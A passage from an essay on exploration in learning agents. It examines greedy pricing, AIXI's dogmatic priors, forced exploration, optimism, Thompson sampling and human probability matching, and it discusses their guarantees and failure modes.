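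A greedy seller with a credence of 2/3 in the flat curve will charge 1, because it estimates that a customer buys at price *x* with probability 1 − 0.5*x*, and the expected profit *x*(1 − 0.5*x*) is highest at *x* = 1. Its credence stays at 2/3 forever. A seller that starts with a different credence can drift toward 2/3. By Harrison and colleagues' formula, a greedy seller that starts at 0.5 always ends up at 2/3 if the flat curve is correct, and does so half the time if the steep curve is correct. In their simulations, the greedy seller fell further behind a seller who knew the correct curve as the number of customers grew. After 500 customers, its loss equalled the expected profit from about 27 customers at the best price.

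Harrison and colleagues propose two remedies. The first forbids prices too close to 1. The second makes the seller charge an experimental price whenever its credence comes within a set distance of 2/3. Under either rule, the seller's total expected loss stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive. In simulations with 2,000 customers, the seller lost the equivalent of about seven customers' profit under the best version of the first rule and about four under the best version of the second.

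This case is weaker evidence against the whole-plan view than it may seem, because the greedy seller ignores the value of information, and a planner that counted it might well have run the same experiments. McLennan's result is more relevant because his seller did count the value of information and could still end up at an uninformative price. Greedy pricing doesn't always fail. Harrison and colleagues found that with another pair of demand curves, the greedy price jumps over the uninformative one and the seller learns the truth quickly.

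Many firms estimate demand and then choose the price that would be best if the estimate were exactly right. Keskin and Zeevi (2018), in *On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control*, showed that a decision-maker who acts this way can settle on a wrong estimate and stop making choices that would test it.

### The dogmatic prior

The seller in the pricing examples considers only a few possible demand curves. AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers far more possibilities. It gives some credence to every computable environment, meaning roughly every environment that a computer program could simulate, and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but it shows what the whole-plan view implies for an agent with unlimited computing power.

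AIXI never rules out a computable truth in advance, but it can still fail to find it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any computable course of action, however poor, there are starting credences that keep AIXI on that course as long as it expects more than some small reward ε from it. They call these credences a dogmatic prior.

Leike and Hutter construct such a prior by adding an environment to an ordinary spread of credence over all computable environments. The added environment behaves just as the ordinary spread predicts while the agent stays on the chosen course. Once the agent departs from that course, its reward is 0 forever, an outcome they call hell. The agent gives the added environment a credence of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary spread the rest.

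While the agent stays on course, both parts make the same predictions, so nothing it sees can change its credence in hell. If ε is 0.1, that credence stays at about 0.91. If the best possible future is worth 1, departing from the course is worth at most about 0.09, because the agent thinks it has only a 9% chance of avoiding hell. The agent therefore stays on course, which is worth more than 0.1.

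Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that receives a reward of 1 each time it correctly predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s. A dogmatic prior can keep the agent following a policy that gets only every third digit right, even though random guessing would get half of them right. The agent will abandon the policy only if it comes to expect almost no reward from it, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that by then it has little to lose by switching.

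The theorem shows only that some starting credences have this effect, and Leike and Hutter call the ones they constructed unnatural. They also note that following the whole-plan ranking does eventually lead to optimal behavior if the agent can always get from any situation to any other and looks further and further ahead as time passes.

But an agent can stop exploring without believing in anything as strange as hell. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example similar to the running one, with the same discount factor of 0.9. The familiar option gives a reward of 0.5, and the new one gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent has a credence of 1/2 that this round will never come and 1/4 that the new option gives 1 from the start. It spreads the remaining 1/4 over later rounds, with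 less on more distant ones.

On the scale of the running example, trying the new option at the start is worth at least 5.875, so the agent should explore. But suppose it tries the option around round 100 and gets 0. Its credence that the option will never produce a reward is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 4.55, less than the familiar option's 5. The agent stops trying the new option, even if it would have started to produce rewards at round 150.

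*AIXIjs* (2017) describes the general result in similar terms. The agent eventually decides that its current way of acting is good enough and that the expected payoff doesn't justify more exploration. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn about the actions it avoids. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still treats the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how AIXI can fail and points to added exploration as a remedy.

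### Forcing the agent to explore

The usual goal of such remedies is asymptotic optimality, a guarantee about how well the agent does in the long run. Let V\*(*t*) be the expected value, in the true environment, of the best plan available from round *t* onward, and let V(*t*) be the expected value of what the agent will actually do. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap V\*(*t*) − V(*t*) shrinks to 0 with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the rounds so far shrinks to 0. A weakly optimal agent may go on making serious mistakes forever, provided they become rare enough. The agent with a credence of 0.05 fails both tests if the new option is good, because the gap is 5 in every round.

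The simplest remedy is to make the agent try an option at random in a fixed share of rounds. If it takes the new option in 5% of rounds, it will eventually find out whether the option is good. But if the option is bad, the agent will keep losing 0.5 in 5% of rounds for as long as the rule stays in force. The gap stays at 0.25, and the agent still fails both tests.

A falling rate avoids this. Suppose that from round 2 onward the agent tries the new option with probability 1/*t* in round *t*. The chance that it has still never tried the option by round *N* is

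1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × (*N* − 1)/*N* = 1/*N*,

which shrinks to 0. The agent is therefore certain to try the option eventually, and the share of rounds it gives up to random trials also shrinks to 0. The rate must not fall too fast. With a probability of 1/*t*² in round *t*, the agent would have a 50% chance of never trying the option at all.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, note that simple rules like this are enough in Markov decision processes, where what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action. They may not be enough in other environments. Suppose the agent can test the new option only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. If it explores with probability 1/*t* in round *t*, it has about a 29% chance of never testing the option. A rate that falls more slowly would help here, but opportunities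 to test the option could be even rarer.

BayesExp, a method that Tor Lattimore and Hutter introduced and Jan Leike later revised, bases exploration on how much the agent expects to learn. It measures learning by information gain, which is

the sum over all hypotheses of (new credence) × log(new credence / old credence).

In the running example, an agent that starts with a 0.05 probability that the new option is good gains about 4.32 bits of information if the option turns out good and 0.07 bits if it turns out bad. Its expected gain from one try is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.07, or about 0.29 bits. BayesExp explores whenever the expected gain from a stretch of exploring exceeds a threshold, which it lowers over time. Once the threshold falls below 0.29 bits, the agent will try the new option, whatever reward it expects.

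After trying the action, the agent has nothing more to learn and stops exploring. In the general case, the method requires starting credences that leave only a finite amount of information to gain, so periods of exploration become increasingly rare. BayesExp and a version of Thompson sampling are both weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

The Inquisitive agent, or Inq, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in the 2019 paper, has the stronger guarantee. In each round it considers "expeditions" of every length, where an expedition of *m* steps is the *m*-step plan from which it expects to learn most. It takes the next step of a given expedition with a probability equal to the smaller of

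1/(*m*²(*m* + 1)) and η × the expected information gain,

where η is a constant that sets how much the agent explores. It also considers expeditions that it could have begun a few rounds earlier. If it doesn't draw any expedition, it takes the action at the top of its whole-plan ranking.

Inq follows long expeditions less often than short ones, and it doesn't commit to finishing them. To complete a five-step expedition, it has to draw that expedition in five consecutive rounds. In the running example, with η = 1, the one-step expedition alone gives an agent at 0.05 about a 0.29 chance of trying the new option in each round. Unlike the chance of a random trial at a falling rate, this chance doesn't fall while the agent waits, because there is still just as much to learn.

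Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if it gives the true environment some credence and doesn't become more and more farsighted. A constant discount factor meets the second condition. No computer program can achieve this optimality in every computable environment, so any practical version has to work with a smaller set of hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues tested approximations of Inq in simulated grids where one square gave rewards. On a 10 × 10 grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20 × 20 grid, it again did about as well as BayesExp, and both did better than Thompson sampling.

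These methods, like a coin toss, change what the agent does without first changing its credences. Forced exploration therefore requires the agent to act against its own ranking, but not to believe anything that goes beyond the evidence.

### Two standards of success

By the agent's own credences, a forced try at 0.05 is a mistake that lowers expected value by 0.225. Whether it is a mistake in a more important sense depends on the agent's goal.

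| First choice | Total if the new option is good | Total if it is bad | Expected total at a credence of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar option, and never try the new one | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| New option, then the better of the two | 10 | 4.5 | 4.775 |

Someone who judges plans by the last column will not try the new option, but someone who wants to do reasonably well whichever hypothesis is true will look at the two middle columns. Trying the option can earn at most 0.5 less than the better choice, while never trying it can earn 5 less. Francetich and Kreps contrast two similar standards in their work on choosing tools. One first requires that a method be certain to learn enough of the truth for its losses to eventually stop. The other, which they adopt and which is more usual in economics, ranks methods by their expected discounted reward.

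There is a good argument for the second standard. Suppose a hundred agents are in this position, each with a credence of 0.05, and the credences are accurate, so that five of the new options are good. If every agent tries its option, five gain 5 each and 95 lose 0.5 each, for a total gain of 25 and a total loss of 47.5. If none of them tries, five are unlucky and miss a good option, but a rule that had all hundred try would lose the group more than it gained.

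The argument depends on the credences being accurate, and the case for forced exploration is strongest when they may not be. If ten of the hundred options were good, the trials would gain 50 and lose 45. A defender of the whole-plan view can answer that an agent with such doubts should already have included them in its credence. Suppose the agent thinks its evidence is equally likely to support 0.05 or 0.2. Its overall credence should then be 0.125, which is above 1/11, so it would rank trying the option first without being forced to explore.

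This answer works when the agent can describe its doubts and put numbers on them. It doesn't help an agent with a dogmatic prior, which has no doubts of the relevant kind. But an engineer who builds a learning program and suspects that its starting credences are poor can have good reason, by the engineer's own credences, to make it explore, even though the program then acts against its own ranking.

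Asymptotic optimality is also an odd goal for an agent that discounts future rewards. The guarantee sets no deadline, so an agent that first tried the new option after a million rounds could still satisfy it. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first hundred rounds makes up less than 0.003% of the total discounted value at the start, so the agent then has almost no reason of its own to want the guarantee.

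### When a trial can't be undone

In the running example, a failed try lowers the agent's total payoff by only 0.5. Suppose instead that taking a bad new option once reduces the agent's payoff to 0 in every later round, whatever it does. If the agent's credence that the option is good is *p*, trying it is worth 10*p* and the familiar option is worth 5, so a planner will try it only if *p* is above 1/2. At 0.3 it will refuse, because the try is worth only 3. An agent that tries the option at random with probability 1/*t* in round *t* will do so sooner or later, and seven times in ten it will receive nothing from then on.

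This agent still counts as asymptotically optimal because the definition compares it with the best plan available from its current state, and once it has ruined itself, no plan can get more than 0. Leike and Hutter gave this as a reason to doubt the whole criterion. They added that BayesExp must take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

In the 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues proved that the problem affects every strongly asymptotically optimal agent if no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly the highest possible reward forever. In such an environment, if a situation keeps coming up, the agent will carry out every computable plan from it, for any number of steps, infinitely many times.

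To see why, suppose an agent has jumped off a cliff three times and will never do so again. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen but in which a fourth jump brings the highest reward forever. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to succeed in that environment too, and only a fourth jump could show the agent whether it is there. The same reasoning applies after the fourth jump and every later one.

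If the agent keeps getting opportunities to do something that has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, it will take them repeatedly. Its chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 0.7%, and over an endless run the chance falls to 0. It can survive only if the opportunities stop. Cohen and colleagues count that as incapacitation, since an agent in the real world that can no longer destroy itself has lost much of its power to act. They proved a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. BayesExp, Inq and the Thompson sampling agent try everything even without the assumption about the environment.

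One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out. A planner that followed its whole-plan ranking would also have stayed on the ground, because it would have counted the chance of dying against the experiment. Cohen and colleagues say that AIXI's tendency to stop exploring seems reasonable in light of their theorem.

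Much research on learning agents avoids the difficulty by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. That is reasonable for a video game that restarts or a seller who charges one customer the wrong price, but not for a doctor testing a drug that may be fatal. Other researchers let the agent explore only with actions it can probably reverse, or have it ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues compare this to the way parents try to arrange things so that a child may break an arm but not a neck.

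They proposed their own agent, Mentee, which never chooses an exploratory action itself. Instead, it sometimes lets a mentor choose, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from what follows. Otherwise it follows its own ranking of whole plans. They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking the mentor to choose falls to 0. They also tested it in a 10 × 10 grid where about a fifth of the squares held permanent traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three other agents, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked the mentor to choose in about 7% of rounds.

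Mentee's safety while exploring depends on the mentor, and it may still enter a trap while following its own ranking. Mentee also gives up the guarantee that motivated forced exploration. If the mentor in the running example never takes the new option, a Mentee with a credence of 0.05 won't take it either, so it will never find out whether the option is good.

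## The view that exploring means acting on a belief one does not hold

Forced exploration overrides the agent's own choice. Optimism and Thompson sampling let the agent choose, but it chooses the action that would look best if some hypothesis it doesn't believe were true. Optimism uses a favorable hypothesis, and Thompson sampling uses one drawn at random.

### Optimism

An option's upper confidence bound is the highest average payoff it could plausibly have, given its results so far. The bound is far above the observed average when the agent has tried the option only a few times, and it gets closer to that average as results accumulate.

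Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, built a rule on such bounds. The agent tracks a leader, the option with the highest average among those it has tried in at least a fixed share of rounds. It considers the options in turn, one per round, and tries the option under consideration if that option's bound is at least as high as the leader's average. Otherwise, it takes the leader.

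Many later rules do without a leader and simply take the option with the highest bound. In one version that Russo and colleagues discuss, an option with *s* successes and *f* failures by round *t* gets the score

*s*/(*s* + *f*) + √(1.5 × log *t* / (*s* + *f*)).

The three levers described earlier have won 600 times in 1,000 pulls, 400 times in 1,000 and twice in five. Their scores are about 0.71, 0.51 and 1.91, so the agent pulls the third. If that lever goes on winning 40% of the time, its score will fall below the first lever's once it has been pulled about 120 times in all, and the agent will go back to the first. Because log *t* keeps growing slowly, the agent never permanently stops pulling any lever.

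Researchers usually judge these rules by regret, the total payoff an agent loses by not taking the best option in every round. Lai and Robbins proved that any rule that does reasonably well whatever the payoffs are must keep trying inferior options at some minimum rate. If payoffs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an option's average is *d* below the best, the rule must try that option at least about 2 log *n* / *d*² times in *n* rounds, when *n* is large. For a difference of 0.5, that is about 55 times in the first thousand rounds and 110 times in the first million. Their rule achieves this minimum in the long run. Lai's *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* showed that rules of this type are also optimal in the long run by Bayesian standards. So over a long run without discounting, an optimist may give up little, judged by its own credences.

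Optimism works less well when each choice combines many uncertain things. Russo and colleagues simulated a website that shows each user 100 items out of 1,000 and tries to get a click. Over 20,000 rounds, the standard optimistic rule had a regret of about 1,223 missed clicks, compared with 135 for greedy choice and 72 for Thompson sampling. The rule scored each list as if every item on it were as attractive as the evidence allowed, but its estimates were very unlikely to be too low for all 100 items at once. Cutting the uncertainty bonus to a twentieth reduced the regret to 115. In a smaller test, with lists of ten chosen from 50 items, a tuned optimistic rule did slightly better than Thompson sampling.

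Francetich and Kreps describe an optimistic rule under which the agent ignores every hypothesis with a credence at or below some cut-off, then acts as if the most favorable remaining hypothesis were true. In the running example, an agent with a credence of 0.05 in the new option will try it at once if the cut-off is 0.01 and never try it if the cut-off is 0.1. With a cut-off of exactly 1/11, the optimistic agent acts the same way as one that follows its whole-plan ranking, but without calculating the value of information.

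### Thompson sampling

In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (1933), William R. Thompson saw no objection to using data, "however meagre", to guide actions that could not wait for more. He accepted, though, that there were serious objections to drawing conclusions from so few observations. His method lets an agent act on weak evidence without treating the matter as settled.

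In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It draws one hypothesis at random, with a probability equal to its credence in that hypothesis.
2. It takes the action that would be best if the hypothesis were true.
3. It sees the result and updates its credences on the evidence in the usual way.

In the next round it makes a new draw from the updated credences.

The agent takes an action *a* whenever it draws a hypothesis under which *a* is best. So the probability that it takes *a* is

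the sum of its credences in all the hypotheses under which *a* is best,

and this is simply its credence that *a* is the best action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses this equality to define the method, which also goes by the name of probability matching.

The agent draws a plausible success rate for each of the three levers and pulls the lever with the highest draw. It pulls the first lever with probability 0.82, the third with probability 0.18, and the second almost never. An agent that explored by picking levers at random would waste trials on the second lever by pulling it as often as the third.

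The hypotheses don't have to be detailed. *MINTS* (Wang, 2026) describes a version in which the agent has credences only about which option is best. The agent draws an option from these credences and takes it, without drawing a payoff. Wang proved that this version's regret is close to the lowest possible, and that in the standard problem its long-run regret matches the limit that Lai and Robbins found.

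### The sampler in the running example

Suppose the agent's credence that the new option is good is 0.05. On average, it draws that hypothesis in one round out of twenty, and then tries the option. In the other rounds it takes the familiar option and learns nothing, so its credence is still 0.05 at the next draw. After 14 rounds, it is more likely than not to have tried the new option.

Let G be the sampler's expected total if the new option is good. With probability 0.05, the agent tries the option now and gets a total of 10. Otherwise it gets 0.5 this round and is in the same position in the next, so

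G = 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.9G),

which gives G = 6.72. If the option is bad, a try is worth 4.5 instead of 10, and the same calculation gives 4.83. By the agent's own credences, its expected total is 0.05 × 6.72 + 0.95 × 4.83, or 4.92. That is slightly less than the 5 it would get by never trying.

The sampler gives up 0.08 in expected value. In return, if the option is good, it gets 1.72 more than an agent that never tries it, and if the option is bad, it gets only 0.17 less.

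| Credence in the new option | Never try it | Try it at once | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 4.775 | 4.92 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 6.15 | 5.93 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 8.9 | 8.80 |

The sampler's expected total is always between the other two because, in this example, sampling amounts to trying the unfamiliar option after a random delay. At 0.05 it sometimes explores even though its whole-plan ranking favors the familiar option. At 0.3 it should explore at once but usually waits. At 0.8 it takes the familiar option one time in five, although that option is lower in both rankings and gives it no new information.

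Unlike a planner, the sampler can't permanently abandon a good option after bad luck. In the earlier variant where a good option gives no reward half the time, the planner gave up after two failures. The sampler waits longer and longer between tries, but its credence that the option is good never reaches 0, so it always tries again, and a good option will eventually give a reward.

### Sharing control among hypotheses

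Most defenses of Thompson sampling are based on its results. In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant argues that there is also something right about letting each hypothesis control the agent's actions in proportion to the agent's credence in it.

He compares three ways for an agent to choose when it cares only about its reward in the present round. It can take the action with the highest expected reward. It can hold a weighted vote, adding up its credence in the hypotheses that imply each action is best and taking the action with the highest total. Or it can use Thompson sampling.

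Garrabrant shows that voting and sampling differ only in the kind of average they maximize. Let *q* be the probability with which the agent will try the new option, and suppose its credence in that option is 0.05. An agent that votes maximizes the ordinary average probability of taking the best action, which is

0.05 × *q* + 0.95 × (1 − *q*).

This is highest at *q* = 0, so the agent never tries the option. The sampler maximizes the geometric average, which multiplies the two probabilities after raising each to the power of its credence:

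*q*^0.05 × (1 − *q*)^0.95.

The geometric average is 0 at *q* = 0, because one of its factors is 0. It is highest at *q* = 0.05, the probability with which a Thompson sampler tries the option. Maximizing it therefore gives some weight to every hypothesis in which the agent has some credence. Garrabrant compares this to proportional representation.

His main example is a hypothesis that is almost entirely correct but predicts that wolves will eat the agent if it takes a certain action. Suppose the agent gives this hypothesis a credence of 0.6 and gives the true hypothesis, under which the action is safe and best, a credence of 0.4. An agent that votes will avoid the action, and an agent that maximizes expected reward will also avoid it if being eaten is bad enough. Neither will ever see evidence against the false hypothesis, because all its other predictions come true. The sampler takes the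 action in about two rounds out of five, and it can drop the false hypothesis the first time no wolves appear.

If the hypothesis predicts wolves only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, random trials at a falling rate may miss all of those days. The sampler has a 0.4 chance of taking the action on each of those days, so its chance of missing them all shrinks to 0 as more of them pass. It also stops exploring once all the hypotheses it still takes seriously agree on what to do. Garrabrant sketches a proof that the probability of taking the best action approaches 1, provided the agent gives the true hypothesis some credence and the best action beats the others by some fixed margin.

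The example is persuasive because the wolves aren't real. If they were, a sampler with 0.99 credence that they exist would still take the action one day in a hundred, until the wolves killed it. When a trial can't be undone, sampling therefore has the same weakness as forced exploration.

### The six-digit lock

A commenter on Garrabrant's post raised a different objection that doesn't involve permanent harm. An agent has a suitcase with a six-digit lock. In each round, the agent gets 10 for guessing the combination, 1 for a wrong guess, and 9 for passing. Each of the million combinations is best under one hypothesis, but passing isn't best under any. A Thompson sampler therefore never passes and makes about half a million wrong guesses on average before it finds the combination.

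The wrong guesses do rule out combinations. The commenter answered this by supposing that an agent that passes can also test one combination and still get 9 whatever the result. The agent then learns as much by passing as by guessing. The sampler still guesses, and it loses 8 each time it is wrong, or about 4 million in total.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) give a similar example in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. One option is known to give a reward slightly below 1. Among *n* others, one gives 1 and the rest give 0. If the known option gives 0.99 and there are a thousand others, the sampler loses about 500 in its first thousand rounds. An agent that has a discount factor of 0.9 and follows its ranking of whole plans takes the known option every time and loses 10 over the same rounds.

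In both cases the sampler ignores how badly an action will turn out if the hypothesis it has drawn is false. This can be an advantage, because a far-fetched hypothesis can't dominate the agent's choices just because it predicts an enormous reward. But it also means the sampler never chooses an option that is only nearly best under every hypothesis.

One possible fix is to treat the combination as random within a single hypothesis. The agent then averages over the combinations before choosing, and it passes. But in the running example, the same fix would merge "good" and "bad" into the single hypothesis that the new option has a 5% chance of paying, and the agent would never try it. The sampler's choice therefore depends on how it divides up its uncertainty, while an agent that maximizes expected payoff makes the same choice under any division.

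Garrabrant accepts that where to draw these boundaries depends on context. The person who replied to the commenter agreed that the averaging need not happen where Thompson sampling does it, and defended the method by its long-run guarantees instead. Leike and colleagues show how much the choice of hypotheses matters. An agent may be able to treat its average forecast over all its hypotheses as one more hypothesis. If it gives that hypothesis a credence near 1, it will follow its whole-plan ranking almost all the time while still using Thompson sampling.

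The sampler also never takes actions that are useful only for the information they give. Russo and colleagues describe a problem with 100 options, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the others give 0. An extra option never gives more than 0.5, but its reward reveals which of the 100 is the good one. A planner with enough rounds left would start with the extra option. The sampler tries the 100 one by one instead, because the extra option isn't best under any hypothesis.

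Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, show that optimistic rules can fail in similar ways when one action gives information about others. They propose a rule that involves no pretense. The agent chooses the probabilities of its actions so as to minimize

(expected regret this round)² / (expected information about which action is best).

In the version of the lock with free tests, passing gives as much information as guessing, with much less regret, so an agent using this rule passes. In simulations of standard bandit problems, where optimism and Thompson sampling were already known to work well, the rule did better than both.

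### How long to act on a draw

In problems that take many steps, a sampler must also decide how long to act on each hypothesis it draws. Russo and colleagues give the example of an agent in the middle of a long row of squares, with a reward at one end, though the agent doesn't know which. If it draws a new hypothesis after every step, it wanders back and forth. If each end is ten steps away and the agent has only ten steps, it then has about one chance in a thousand of reaching the reward. If it keeps the same hypothesis for all ten steps, it reaches an end and finds out where the reward is.

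The agent that Leike and colleagues study therefore follows each hypothesis long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted value ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9, covering 99% takes 44 rounds. They prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning its expected shortfall from the best available plan shrinks to 0. The result holds for any countable set of environments that includes the true one. If the agent can also recover from its mistakes and its discounting meets certain conditions, its average regret per round shrinks to 0 as well.

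The agent can still make mistakes forever, as long as they become less and less likely. Suppose it can earn 0.5 per round where it is, or walk two steps to a locked door that may open at some unknown time. The door never opens, but the agent can't rule out every later opening time, so it sets out for the door again and again. Halfway there, it would do best to turn back, but it keeps to the hypothesis it sampled, walks on, and loses another round's payoff. Leike and colleagues use a similar example to prove that their agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

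### What sampling optimizes

Thompson sampling doesn't calculate the value of information, so it is not obvious why it works as well as it does. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi looked for an explanation in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*. They showed that, in a choice between two options, the sampler behaves as if it were solving a small optimization problem in each round. Let *M* be the payoff the agent would expect if it could learn which option was better before choosing, and let *x* be the payoff it expects from its actual choice. The sampler's choice probabilities are the ones that minimize

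(*M* − *x*)² + ν*x*,

where ν measures how unsure the agent still is about which option is better.

In the running example, ν is 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 0.095 at a credence of 0.05. An agent that knew which option was better would expect 0.525 this round, and greedy choice gives 0.5. The sum is smallest at *x* = 0.4775, which is what the sampler expects when it tries the new option one time in twenty. Without the second term, the agent would be greedy. That term pushes it away from greedy choice while it is unsure which option is better, and disappears once it knows.

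Thompson sampling therefore responds to uncertainty, but not to how much resolving that uncertainty would gain. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi compared it with a plan that minimizes the undiscounted sum of squared expected regrets over all future rounds, and the plan had substantially lower regret in their simulations. In the running example, both this plan and Russo and Van Roy's rule try the new option with probability *p*/(1 − 2*p*) when the credence *p* is below 1/3. At a credence of 0.05, that is one time in 18, so the sampler's rate of one in 20 is almost right. At 0.3, it is three times in four, so the sampler's rate of three in ten is much too low.

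### When later payoffs count for less

The guarantees for optimism and sampling mostly concern the long run. Francetich and Kreps tested both rules on agents that discount later payoffs. In each round of their simulations, an agent chose which of four tools to carry. Each tool cost 2 or 3 per round and was worth about 15 in a round when it was useful. The agent had credences about how often each tool would be useful. Francetich and Kreps ran every rule 10,000 times in each of twelve settings, with discount factors of 0.9, 0.96 and 0.99.

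The sampler and the optimist usually found the best set of tools by round 450, but earned little in the early rounds. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.96, their overall results were mediocre or worse. A one-step lookahead rule that includes the value of learning ranked first or second among the usable rules in every setting. Francetich and Kreps prove that this rule, unlike the sampler, can get stuck forever on an inferior choice. For an impatient agent, the rule's higher early payoffs outweighed that risk.

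Francetich and Kreps attribute the poor start to the weakness that the lock shows. Suppose an agent has a credence of 1/2 in each of two hypotheses. Under the first, tool A is worth 10 and tool B is worth 8. Under the second, A is worth nothing and B is worth 9. The optimist takes A because 10 is the highest payoff it thinks possible, and the sampler takes A half the time, even though A's expected payoff is 5 and B's is 8.5.

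So they also tested a more cautious optimist. It picks the tool with the highest expected payoff in the present round, but only from tools that are best under some plausible hypothesis. It outperformed the sampler in all twelve settings and the ordinary optimist in eleven, though it lacks some of the ordinary optimist's long-run guarantees.

These results come from small, artificial problems in which the agent's starting credences were accurate. Francetich and Kreps warn that rules that rely on credences may perform disastrously when the credences are badly wrong.

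### Whether the explorer has changed its beliefs

A sampler may have a credence of 0.05 that the new option is good. If it draws that hypothesis, it acts as it would if it were certain the option was good. Whether it has experimented with its beliefs depends on what counts as a belief.

If a belief is whatever guides the agent's choice, the sampler believes for one round, or for 44, that the option is good, and exploring requires a change of belief without evidence. But an agent whose draws were its beliefs would be easy to exploit. After drawing "good", it would pay 0.9 for a ticket that pays 1 if the option is good. After drawing "bad" in the next round, it would sell the ticket back for 0.1, losing 0.8 without learning anything.

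The agent also couldn't learn from the trial if its credence in "good" had risen to 1, because its credence in "bad" would then be 0 and no result could raise it. The sampler can learn that the option is bad only because it has kept its old credence of 0.05 and updates that. So even on this view of belief, the agent must have a second set of beliefs that the draw doesn't change.

On this view, we would also have to attribute false beliefs to agents that plainly don't have them, such as the patient agent that turns down a sure 0.8 because of the Gittins index. Optimistic scores are even harder to count as beliefs. The score of 1.91 for the third lever can't be a belief about its success rate, because no success rate can be higher than 1.

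The agent's beliefs are better understood as the credences it stores, updates on evidence and would use to price a bet. On that view, neither rule changes the agent's beliefs in order to explore. The sampler's credence is 0.05 both before and after the draw, and it changes only when the agent sees the new option's reward. Aronowitz defends a different kind of exploring, in which the belief itself changes for the sake of what the agent may learn.

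But this view also makes the sampler harder to defend. If it believed the new option was good, trying it would obviously make sense. With a credence of 0.05 that the option is good, the sampler acts against its whole-plan ranking when it tries it, just as an agent under forced exploration does, and it needs the same kind of justification. That justification could come from doubts about its starting credences or from a wish to do fairly well whichever hypothesis is true.

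## The view that belief and action can be held apart

In the running example, the agent has to take the new option to find out whether it is good. The same choice determines both what the agent gets and what it learns, so exploring can look like acting against a belief. An agent that can learn about an option without taking it can choose whatever it believes is best and still discover that it was wrong.

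### Guessing cards

In *Lawful Uncertainty*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses experiments in which people guess the color of the next card. The cards are 70% blue and 30% red, in random order. Someone who always bets on blue wins 70% of the time. Most people instead bet on each color about as often as it comes up, which psychologists call probability matching. They win 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58% of the time. In one experiment, people who earned a nickel for each correct guess chose the more common color 76% of the time, which wins about 60% of the time.

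Many of these people suspect a pattern. Yudkowsky doesn't blame them for looking for one, but he objects to their betting on their guesses. If people see every card whatever they bet, someone with a hunch that the next card is red can note it, bet on blue, and see whether the hunch was right. Betting on red lowers the chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.3 and provides no extra information.

This advice doesn't work for bandit problems. An agent that privately guesses the new option is good but always takes the familiar one will never find out whether the guess was right.

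The nickel experiment, which Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards published in 1966, separated learning from betting even more strictly. Rakow, Newell and Zougkou (2010) describe it in *The role of working memory in information acquisition and decision making*. The experiment used two lights instead of cards. On each of 1,000 trials, participants could either see which light came on or bet on one without seeing the result. The best plan was to watch for a while and then always bet on the light that came on more often. Participants watched about ten times as often as they should have, and still divided their bets between the two lights. Those bets can't have been useful exploration, because participants learned nothing from betting.

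Researchers still dispute why people match probabilities. In *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017) tested 84 people on a similar 70/30 task, showing them after each choice what both options would have paid. They estimated that 85% of participants looked for patterns, but that this had only a 6% impact on performance, compared with 13% for giving too much weight to recent results and 19% for exploration. They suggest that uncertainty may trigger exploration even when exploring cannot reveal a better option. However, the models used for such estimates usually represent exploration as a tendency to act at random, which makes it hard to distinguish from carelessness.

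Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, found that people came closer to always choosing the best option with three options than with two. Baboons did so with two or three options, as long as a wrong choice simply earned nothing. Saldana and colleagues conclude that people match probabilities when it takes little effort to look for a pattern. On either explanation, people keep investigating through their bets when they could do so without loss by watching.

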